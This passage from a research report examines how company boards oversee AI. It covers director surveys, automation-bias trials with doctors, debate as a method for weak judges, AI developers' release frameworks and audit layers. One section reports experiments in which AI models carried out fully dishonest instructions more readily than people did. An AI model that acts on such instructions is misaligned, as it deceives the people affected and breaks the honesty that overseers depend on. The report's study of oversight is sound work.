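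ECGI's *Boards and AI*, written by a governance director at the development lender IDB Invest, reports on a survey of 263 directors in Latin America and the Caribbean. A third had received some training in AI, and they were only modestly more confident than the rest. Boards with regular agenda time, a specialised committee, outside expertise or clear triggers for escalating a problem reported much deeper discussions. The article concludes that boards find it harder to ask the right questions and challenge management's assumptions than to understand how AI works. Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland's *Equipping governance professionals to lead AI conversations* similarly names a lack of confidence, rather than of knowledge, as the main constraint on oversight. More confidence would help a director who suspects a problem but keeps quiet, though it would do harm if a director misread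 a test report and reassured the rest of the board.

### Who teaches the board

Much of what directors learn about AI comes through the executives they oversee. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), produced with the Society for Corporate Governance, surveyed mainly company secretaries and in-house lawyers. Among the 69 public companies that answered a question about the previous six months, 77% had held management briefings or education sessions at board meetings. Directors had taken courses elsewhere at 39% of the companies, and external experts had given presentations at 26%. Executives surveyed by the Conference Board reported more outside help, with 42% saying their boards consult external advisers to build knowledge.

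In Aghion and Tirole's model, executives can gain by keeping the board uninformed about a project they want. They can do this even while educating directors about AI. The bank's executives could give an excellent talk on how AI agents work without mentioning that the bank's own agent has trouble with handwritten letters. Directors would have a better chance of hearing about that problem if internal audit or an adviser chosen by the board ran one session in three.

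### What companies disclose

Company filings provide evidence that doesn't depend on directors' views of their own knowledge. The Conference Board found that 12% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a risk in 2023, and 83% did in 2025. The share of their directors with disclosed AI expertise rose only from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025. Over the same period, the share with disclosed technology expertise rose from 20% to 51%, so boards may be appointing directors with broader technology backgrounds who know something about AI.

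*Corporate AI Governance* (2026), by the Montreal research consortium IVADO, covers the companies in the TSX 60, an index of large Canadian companies. IVADO found that 93% of them named AI as a significant risk in 2026, up from 75% in 2025. The share reporting direct board oversight of AI rose from 58% to 87%. Yet only 6% of TSX 60 directors met the researchers' criteria for AI literacy, according to Kervin's *AI oversight is growing faster than board expertise in Canada* (2026).

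A company can easily name a risk or write that its board oversees AI. IVADO notes that few of the companies detail what they have done about the risks. *Power Steering, Not a Brake*, by the director-recruitment firm Egon Zehnder, warns of "compliance theater", in which committees meet and review slides to no effect. It argues that this can be worse than doing nothing, because directors feel protected and stop asking whether anything works.

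US figures on oversight are far lower. ISS, which advises shareholders on how to vote, examined 3,048 US companies for *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) and found that 8% disclosed board oversight of AI and 9% had AI policies. ISS-Corporate's *Artificial Intelligence and Governance* reports that in 2025, 22% of the large companies in the S&P 500 disclosed board oversight and 24% disclosed policies, compared with 6% for both in the Russell 3000, a much broader index. IVADO's oversight figure for large Canadian companies is about four times that of the S&P 500, probably because IVADO accepted looser wording as evidence of oversight, not because Canadian boards are that much more attentive. IVADO's figures are also a year newer, which may explain some of the difference.

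Counts of expert directors differ for similar reasons. *How Do Public Companies Manage and Disclose AI Risk?*, by the Canadian law firm Fasken, looked for directors with specific AI knowledge. *Enhancing AI Governance*, by Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood for the index company MSCI, required professional experience or an advanced degree in the field and did not count experience on other boards.

| Count | Companies | Result |
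|---|---|---|
| Axios, citing another report | S&P 500 | 13% of companies have a director with AI expertise |
| ISS | 3,048 US companies | 16% of companies |
| Fasken | Canadian public companies | 20% of companies |
| Tufford and colleagues | 1,120 large and mid-sized companies in developed markets | 25% of companies, but 2% of directors |

The S&P 500 companies are bigger than most of those ISS examined and should find it easier to attract specialists, so their lower figure suggests a stricter definition of expertise. The last row can look alarming because few directors are experts, or reassuring because a quarter of companies still have one, since most of the experts sit on only one board.

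Tufford and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 model read each director's published biography three times and took the majority verdict. Their analysts checked 254 biographies by hand and estimated that the model was 97% accurate. That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because the model found expertise in about 2.5% of the directors who had a biography. If that rate is roughly right, a program that labelled every director a non-expert would also have scored about 97%. The researchers could not find biographies for 21% of directors and counted them as non-experts.

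The trend in this study is more reliable than the percentages themselves. Many directors may have added AI to their biographies after ChatGPT appeared, so the researchers applied each person's latest biography to the whole period. The rise from 15% of companies in December 2021 to 25% in June 2025 therefore reflects directors joining and leaving boards. But the bank's shareholders can't learn from a career biography whether a director who managed a machine-learning team in 2015 would spot a flaw in an AI agent's tests today.

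### Whether a board needs an AI expert

The case for appointing an expert is that a board can't question what it doesn't understand. Tufford and colleagues say that directors need enough expertise to ask management meaningful questions, and that training existing directors may take too long. At the bank, a director who had built AI systems might ask whether the agent could tell it was being tested. The others might not know this was possible. An adviser could tell them, but someone would first have to see the need for one. Advisers are also seldom in the room when an executive mentions in passing that the agent no longer waits for a clerk.

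In *Board Oversight of AI*, Gesser, Juergens and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Debevoise, a firm that advises boards, argue against reserving a board seat for an AI expert. They think other directors may defer to the expert, challenge management less and lose the incentive to learn about AI themselves. Few people have both deep knowledge of AI and the other qualities a public company's director needs, and many of them have investments in AI companies or ties to suppliers. Directors can instead rely on executives and outside advisers, as section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute allows, though the advice may still be wrong.

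Deference is the strongest of these objections, but its force depends on what the directors would otherwise do. If ten directors follow one expert, the board has only one informed judgement. Without the expert, the ten might follow the executive who proposed the agent, and the board would have no independent judgement. The expert makes things worse only if the others would have asked good questions on their own, or if the expert has a stake in the outcome. For example, a former executive of the bank's AI supplier who still holds its shares would be a bad choice.

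The two positions overlap. Gesser and colleagues want every director to have a basic knowledge of AI, but they would still support appointing an AI expert who was otherwise a good candidate. They also accept that a very small percentage of companies depend on AI so heavily that they need an expert on the board. AI developers would be obvious examples. ISS worries about companies that rely on a "lone expert" and lose that person's knowledge when they leave. In the five sectors with the most AI-skilled boards, roughly a third of those boards have two or more directors with AI skills.

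In a foreword to the MSCI paper, Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors suggests a third arrangement, in which an independent AI expert reports regularly to the board. This would suit the bank well because the expert would follow the agent from one quarter to the next and could notice a change that nobody thought to ask about. The board could also replace the expert more easily than a director.

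### Whether expertise changes anything

Tufford and colleagues also tried to measure whether boards use their experts. They counted an expert as "integrated" if the person was independent of management and controlling owners, sat on fewer than four boards, held a leadership post or committee seat, and either owned at least $150,000 of the company's shares or was subject to a share-ownership policy. By June 2025, 14% of all boards had such a director. If 25% of boards had an expert, as the paper reports, more than half of those boards had integrated at least one. This conflicts with the paper's conclusion that most boards that added AI expertise have not integrated it.

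These criteria also describe a director's position, which is only a rough guide to influence. Investors who discussed the findings with MSCI in April 2026 pointed out that a director can sit on a committee without shaping its conclusions. They added that the shareholding test may underrate European boards, which less often pay directors in shares.

Evidence that expert directors improve results is mostly correlational. ISS found that, in the five leading sectors, AI policies and AI-skilled directors tend to occur together, though many companies have the director without the policy. A company that uses a lot of AI has reason to acquire both, so the director may not have caused the policy. The MSCI paper cites research by Hasija and colleagues (2025), who found less misconduct at companies whose lead independent director combined expertise, independence, motivation and enough time. That finding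 applies to the four traits together, and the expertise was not specifically in AI. Well-run companies may also find it easier to recruit such people. Following companies that gained or lost an expert for an unrelated reason, such as a death or a new legal requirement, could provide stronger evidence of cause.

### Directors who use AI to question management

Some directors are trying to make up for their lack of expertise by asking an AI model to suggest questions. In *Board effectiveness* (2026), a survey of more than 500 executives by PwC and The Conference Board, 99% thought boards should use AI for oversight.

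In Deloitte's survey, 71% of the public companies that answered were unsure whether their directors had used AI for meetings in the past six months, and only about 5% knew of directors using it to prepare questions for management. About 47% did not expressly support its use in board work. Fasken cites a Nasdaq study in which 8% of directors and executives said their board used an approved AI tool. By some accounts, though, about two-thirds of directors use AI in their role. If so, many directors are using tools their companies haven't approved, possibly with confidential papers, and the company secretary is unlikely to hear about it.

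Birchall collected examples of bolder uses of AI. Lloyds Banking Group has acknowledged using an AI agent to help plan agendas and analyse material before high-level meetings. The head of Diligent, which sells software to boards, gave two more examples. At one company that buys many others, a director has an AI model argue against every deal. A chief executive has a model play an activist investor. Nobody in the article reports that a board dropped a bad proposal as a result.

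The bank's directors could give a model the supplier's test report and ask what is missing. The model might well point out that every test request was in English, and using it costs almost nothing compared with hiring an adviser. But it can't detect a failed test that executives kept out of the papers, and a director who reads out a question it generated may not be able to judge the answer. If executives used the same model to draft the proposal, it may also miss the same weaknesses when directors use it to review the proposal. Mark Freebairn of the search firm Odgers told Birchall that directors who rely too heavily on such tools could fall into a new kind of groupthink.

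According to the ECGI article, directors who consult AI privately may also arrive at the meeting with different versions of the facts. The bank could reduce this risk by putting the model's objections in the board papers, where executives must answer them in writing and internal audit can check the answers. In Deloitte's survey, only 8% of public companies had told directors to check AI output for accuracy or have a person review it, and 51% had no policy on directors' use of AI.

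## Experiments on people who oversee systems they cannot inspect

The bank's directors will rarely see the agent's individual decisions. They depend on employees to catch its wrong refusals, on executives to give it sensible instructions, and on advisers to help them judge whether it works. Surveys record how well people think they do these jobs, while experimenters can plant an error and count how many people notice it.

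Hardly any participants in these experiments were directors. Most were doctors, AI researchers or people who signed up online, and a wrong answer had little consequence for them. Higher stakes might make people more careful, but a bank employee reviewing the four-hundredth case of the week may be less careful than a doctor who knows that researchers are watching. The results on catching errors apply better to employees who review individual cases than to a board, which meets a few times a year and decides about whole systems.

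### Doctors who follow bad advice

Much of the recent evidence on automation bias comes from medicine, where researchers can write a case with a known diagnosis and supply wrong advice about it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations on three of the cases.

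Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. They also put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

This difference understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the score covers all six cases and three of them came with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the other three. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was presumably larger. Every group had access to AI and had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT did more harm than good or whether the course helped. But it does show that 20 hours of training is not enough to protect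 people from automation bias, which matters to a bank that plans to rely on training alone to prepare its overseers.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its cited sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

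Doctors who had the right answer kept it about 65% of the time when the assistant was wrong. They abandoned it in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a cited source supported the assistant, but in only 2 of 25 when they saw no support. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive citations at random, so some of the difference may come from harder questions. Still, an agent that attaches a page of the borrower's bank statement to each proposed refusal will look more convincing to the bank's employees, whether or not the page justifies the refusal.

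Hiding the agent's recommendation until an employee has recorded a view may not prevent the employee from wrongly deferring to it. The doctors in Chanda's study all recorded a view first, and some still gave up correct answers. But internal audit can use the recorded views to find every case in which an employee switched to the agent's recommendation, and re-examine those cases first.

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from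 82.3% to 45.5%.

Rates like these determine whether a human check is worth its cost. If employees overturn half of the agent's 200 wrong refusals, 100 borrowers are still wrongly refused. That number rises to 160 if employees overturn only one in five, which is about how often the inexperienced radiologists were right despite a wrong suggestion.

The bank's staff could easily do worse than that. Researchers plant many errors so that they have something to count, but an agent good enough to buy will be wrong far less often. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) points out that a model's high accuracy can make people more likely to accept its errors without noticing. To find out how its staff perform, the bank could plant some wrong recommendations in their ordinary work, count how many they catch, and correct the rest before any borrower receives a letter. Airports test their baggage screeners in much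 the same way, with images of weapons. Directors will learn more by asking every quarter how many planted errors the staff caught than by asking whether there is a human in the loop.

### Warnings, and what a person adds

One remedy for automation bias has done reasonably well in a trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 doctors trained in the use of AI. They assessed six cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case. The colour was based on the average rating that three AI models from different families gave the recommendation. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

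The trial tested both cues together, so it is unclear which one helped. A bank could build something similar cheaply, but models make many of the same errors. An employee might trust a wrong refusal more with a green light than with no light, and the average improvement would hide this.

Trials with doctors have also tested whether a person improves on the AI's own performance. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 US doctors access to GPT-4. Those doctors had a median score of 76%, against 74% for doctors who used only their usual resources, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials with better results for doctors using AI. In the first, from 2025, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients better but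 took longer. In the second, from 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether doctors consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in either trial.

The trials undermine a common assumption among people who approve AI systems, that a system plus a person must be at least as accurate as the system alone. They are weaker evidence for removing the person, because they used written cases. Those suit a model unusually well, since somebody has already decided which facts matter and put them on the page. A doctor on a ward has to work out what to ask, and so does an employee who telephones a borrower about a missed payment.

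### Seeing inside a model may not help people catch its mistakes

The bank's directors have reason to doubt that employees would catch more errors with a simpler agent, even one whose workings fitted on a single page. The evidence comes from an early set of experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018; final version 2021). Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people recruited online estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw its formula and others saw only its prediction, but the predictions were identical.

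People who saw the two-fact formula understood the model in the sense that they were best at predicting its output, but they did not follow it noticeably more closely when it was right. When the model was badly wrong about a few odd apartments, they were less likely to correct it than people who could not see the formula. The researchers suspect that the extra detail distracted participants from the apartment itself.

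The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and an engineer looking for a fault would make much better use of a formula. Directors and hardship staff are more like those participants than like the engineer. *AI Consilium* cites a later randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues with a similar result. Systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and showing them visual explanations did not remove the effect. Research into how models work remains as useful to the specialists who do the testing, but a supplier who offers an "explainable" product should have to show that the explanations help the bank's own employees find mistakes.

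In a 2022 review of 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, the legal scholar Ben Green argued that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable and by giving agencies a nominal overseer to blame. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that their proposed form of human oversight works before they adopt either.

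The newer experiments show that "cannot" is too strong. In Chanda's experiment, doctors who had initially been right resisted wrong advice about two-thirds of the time. In the trial with ChatGPT-5.1, showing doctors the accuracy figure and the traffic lights together raised their scores. Green's proposal still holds, because a company ought to test overseers before relying on them when they may catch anywhere from a fifth to two-thirds of errors.

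### What people do when they can give a machine a goal

Executives are more likely to give an AI agent a target, such as cutting the cost of hardship relief by 15%, than to tell it how to handle each case. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested how the form of an instruction affects honesty. Participants saw the results of die rolls and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others delegated the reporting to a machine. The researchers varied how participants could instruct the machine.

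| How the participant acted | What that involved | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| Without a machine | Reporting each roll personally | About 95% |
| Through rules | Stating what the machine should report for each number | About 75% |
| Through examples | Choosing the data from which the machine would learn | Between the shares for rules and goals |
| Through a goal | Setting a dial between accuracy and profit | 12% to 16% |

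A participant who turns the dial towards profit gets the same money as one who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6", but without having to spell out a lie. The pattern held whether participants chose to delegate or were required to.

In the experiment, a die roll could earn more only if somebody misreported it, so asking for profit amounted to asking for lies. A bank, however, can cut the cost of relief honestly, for instance by spotting trouble earlier, so an executive who only sets a cost target hasn't asked for anything improper. The experiment also involved small amounts of money, and misreporting a die roll doesn't put a family out of its home. More people might hesitate if it did, though executives' bonuses are also larger than the experiment's payments.

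People's willingness to accept through a goal what they would refuse to write down as a rule probably does carry over. If the agent meets its target but internal audit finds that it refuses most borrowers who send handwritten letters, the board can ask the executive responsible whether they would sign a rule to refuse most of those borrowers. If not, the target has produced a policy that nobody was willing to adopt. Nobody can read such a rule off the model, so someone has to reconstruct it from the agent's decisions, preferably before any bonus for meeting the target is paid.

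Handing work to a machine can also remove people who might have objected. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* found that machines were often more willing than humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. The paper, by Köbis and colleagues, also found that an explicit ban on cheating in the user's own instructions restrained the models better than general appeals to ethics, but not completely. The models tested are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. Even so, an executive who sets a cost target for an agent would do well to list the ways it must not save money.

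### Debate before a judge who knows less

Some of the bank board's advisers will disagree with each other, and Goldman thought that a novice could learn a little from watching experts argue. AI researchers have turned this idea into a procedure called *debate*, in which two informed parties argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than either. They hope that a false answer will be harder to defend, because the opponent knows enough to find the weak step and only needs to show the judge that step. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

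In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had AI models debate questions about stories that the judges had not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without debate. Weaker AI models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which was encouraging because more persuasive debaters might have misled them instead.

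Khan's debaters had access to the story, and the judges did not. Results are worse when both have the same information. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews earlier work of this kind, in which debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. In the paper's own experiment, each person judged only one debate, so that one debate couldn't influence the verdict on another. People corrected their judgments, while weaker AI models did not. A board that has a cheap model judge the arguments to save time may therefore lose the benefit that human judges got from debate.

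*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more specific about when debate fails. One AI model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged. Debate beat consultancy, which has no critic, in three of the five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. It worked when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and when the judge treated the criticism as claims to check. In the two combinations where debate made no difference, judges did much less checking of their own when there was a critic.

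Directors might well make the same mistake. After hearing internal audit criticise the executives' proposal, they may assume somebody has checked it and side with the better speaker. In the same paper, rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable, and one independent critique provided most of the benefit. This suggests a modest version of debate for the bank, with a written proposal, a written critique by someone with access to the agent's logs, and a director who looks up at least one disputed fact before the vote. However, the judges in that study were AI models working on problems with checkable answers, so the bank would be guessing that its directors behave similarly.

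In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. They judged more accurately after a debate that presented both sides than after hearing from a single AI consultant, especially if they held mainstream views. Debate also made the sceptics less overconfident. When the consultant argued against what people already believed, their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7% overall, and from 65.5% to 52.6% among those with mainstream views. A board that hears only one persuasive adviser may therefore end up worse informed than if it had heard nobody.

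Persuasive AI could weaken debate too. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models were generally more persuasive than people, but gained less of an advantage from arguing for the truth. The paper suggests that the advantage of arguing for the truth may shrink further as models improve. This seems to conflict with Khan's result, but both could be right, since Khan's debaters faced an opponent and had to quote from a text that somebody could check. Even when participants were at least 90% confident in their answers, 45% of those answers were wrong.

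All of these experiments used questions with a known answer, and in most of them one side argued for that answer. In a boardroom, the supplier may say that the agent is ready and the critic may say that it will be ready after another month of tests, when the right course is to abandon it. Debate helps directors choose between the positions they hear, but someone still has to propose the right one if neither side does.

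### Whether AI can advise the overseer

Directors already ask AI models to suggest questions for management. A model would be more useful if it could tell them which of two technical proposals is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests something close to this, using proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 of them. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs in which a researcher who felt strongly confident had scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

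The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs the margin of error is about ten points either way. Every other model's score was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Human experts scored an estimated 77%, based on researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person whose choice was being tested.

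The human result is less impressive than it looks. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and without selection for confidence. Counting only strongly confident judgments made after discussion raised this to 68%, and Baig and colleagues reached 77% by also keeping only the pairs with a wide gap in scores. Some of the early disagreement came from simple mistakes, such as misreading a proposal. The models made their judgments without discussion. Nobody carried out the research to see which proposals were good, so a model that disagreed with the experts may sometimes have been right.

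The 53% may be the most useful number in the paper for a board. Two experts who each skim a proposal and send in an opinion may be giving the directors little more than noise. Going through their disagreements together takes only an hour, and the directors can ask each expert afterwards how confident they are. The experts should still record their first opinions separately so that the board knows whether they agreed independently.

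Some models shifted their stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points when the order of two proposals changed. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score, it must have got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals answered the same question. This is worse than guessing. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

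This matters because executives usually write the question. If they ask which of two agents would clear the backlog of hardship requests faster, a model may favour the one that fits the request and overlook that neither should be refusing people. A director can guard against some of this by giving the model the proposals without management's framing, asking again with their order reversed, and giving little weight to an answer that changes.

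Performance on other work did not predict these scores. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. A board therefore can't assume that a model that excels at carrying out tasks will also judge proposals well.

Models do much better when they can try an idea and see the result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate AI program ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. Sherburn compared the models with the best attempts by 24 human experts and measured how much computing each needed to reach a given result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

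*TASTE* asks a model for its opinion and gives it no feedback, while *TasteVal* lets the model see when an idea produces a bad result and change course. The bank's directors could therefore ask a model to design tests of the hardship agent instead of asking it whether to approve the agent. The model might propose sending the same request in English and in Spanish, or with the bereavement mentioned on the last page instead of the first. Employees would run the tests, giving the directors results that don't depend on the model's judgement.

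## AI developers: who can stop a release, and when they have done so

The bank can test its hardship agent to learn how the agent treats borrowers, but the bank has no say in the earlier decision about whether the underlying model was safe enough to release. The model's developer made that decision, with far more information than the bank will ever have and far more money at stake.

A developer's safety framework is its published rules on which risks it tests for and who formally decides whether to release a model. Evidence of who can stop a release in practice comes from the few known occasions when somebody held a model back, or could have done so and didn't. Most of the public detail concerns OpenAI, because its directors testified in a lawsuit and two state attorneys general made it accept conditions on how it governs itself.

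### Who decides, according to the frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI won't release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, and it needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

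In the first draft of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023, OpenAI gave the technical work to a preparedness team that had to report regularly to a Safety Advisory Group. This group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, can recommend releasing a model, testing it further or strengthening its protections. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the recommendation then goes to the company's leadership "for final decisions", and leadership may reject it. The advisers therefore work for the people who can overrule them, much like a bank's model reviewers. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of directors, oversees these decisions and can now halt a release.

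Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff reported on what a new model could do, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether to release it. If they decided to go ahead, they had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, before the release. This gave directors a chance to object beforehand. The board approved changes to the policy itself, but the policy didn't require directors to vote on a release.

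At Google DeepMind, the 2025 Frontier Safety Framework had staff look for early signs that a model was approaching a dangerous level of capability. If they found any, they drew up a response plan for approval by internal councils. These councils consist of managers and specialists, not directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
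| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Staff, in a report on the model's capabilities | Staff, in a response plan |
| Who decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal councils |
| What directors do | A committee oversees decisions and can halt a release | Receive the decision and evidence before release | No set role |

Any board can order its executives to stop a release, whether or not a framework mentions it. But directors can use that power only if they hear about a problem before the release, and only OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules provide for such notice.

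Before April 2025, OpenAI said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, the company might release even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Experts disagreed about the update, and some praised OpenAI for publishing it. The exception has some logic, because withholding a model prevents less harm when customers can get a similar one elsewhere. But it also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the others.

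In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it complies with a Californian law and a European code of practice. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, calls the document "watered-down". In its progress report, Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that the new framework omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level, and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. The framework also largely omits models that the company uses only internally. OpenAI (2026) replies, in effect, that it has dropped nothing, since the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes practices beyond what the law requires.

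Both descriptions can be accurate. California can fine a developer for breaking promises in the legal document, so the company has reason to promise less there than in the voluntary one. But the fines are at most $1 million per violation, and OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion in September 2026, so a fine would matter mainly for the publicity.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

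Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to give people with no financial stake in the company some control over it. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some directors, and the plan was for that number to grow to a majority of the board. They don't test models or vote on releases. If they disagreed with a release, their main remedy would be to choose different directors, who could overrule or replace the chief executive.

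This would be too slow to stop a release planned for next week. The Trust is more likely to influence releases through the kind of directors it selects and through executives who expect those directors to object. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it raises the chance that what management wants also suits the board.

Anthropic has said that a large enough supermajority of its shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This protects the company if the trustees act foolishly, but it also makes their control weakest when nearly all the investors oppose them, as could happen over a costly delay to a flagship model.

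### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company a percentage score on each criterion, with quotations and reasons. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

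Risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, had the widest gap between the typical company and the best available practice. The median score was 20%, and copying the best practices would have raised it to 75%. For risk analysis, even the best practices combined reached only 39%. Better analysis may require better science, but a developer could adopt another's governance rules without new research.

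Independent checks were especially rare. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and only Anthropic, at 75%, described such a role in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

A company may have something that its framework scores low for not mentioning. Microsoft, one of the 12, has internal auditors like other large listed companies, whatever its AI framework contains. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice, that they scored the presence of commitments and not their quality, and that scoring involves judgement. They also took their benchmark from an earlier paper that shares an author with theirs. Developers might reasonably object to some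 of the criteria, but they would find it harder to justify a framework that doesn't identify who can veto a release.

The scores also describe documents that have since changed. OpenAI's legal framework came out after the scoring, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was also revising its Preparedness Framework. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without clear justification. They want developers to publish a log explaining each change, so that outsiders can tell sensible corrections from unjustified weakening.

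### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that it asks developers to set up:

1. **Internal controls** monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into systems.
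2. **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator** independently assesses whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Most boards get their information from executives, but under the accord the committee would hear about the same controls from three groups with different interests. However, Mascellino doesn't mention the committee having the power to stop a release, which OpenAI's committee already has.

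The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) notes a vague reference to possible future laws and reports that Anthropic's Amodei called the accord only "a start". The accord may still have some effect in court. If a developer agreed to create a board committee and never did, shareholders could cite that when claiming that directors had breached their duty of oversight.

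OpenAI has since begun something close to the third layer. In November 2026 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The published protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and when the assessors may publish.

### What internal audit would involve

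The second layer, internal audit, is new to many developers, or at least to their frameworks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how it might work. A chief audit executive would propose which parts of the company to examine over the coming months, and the board would approve the plan.

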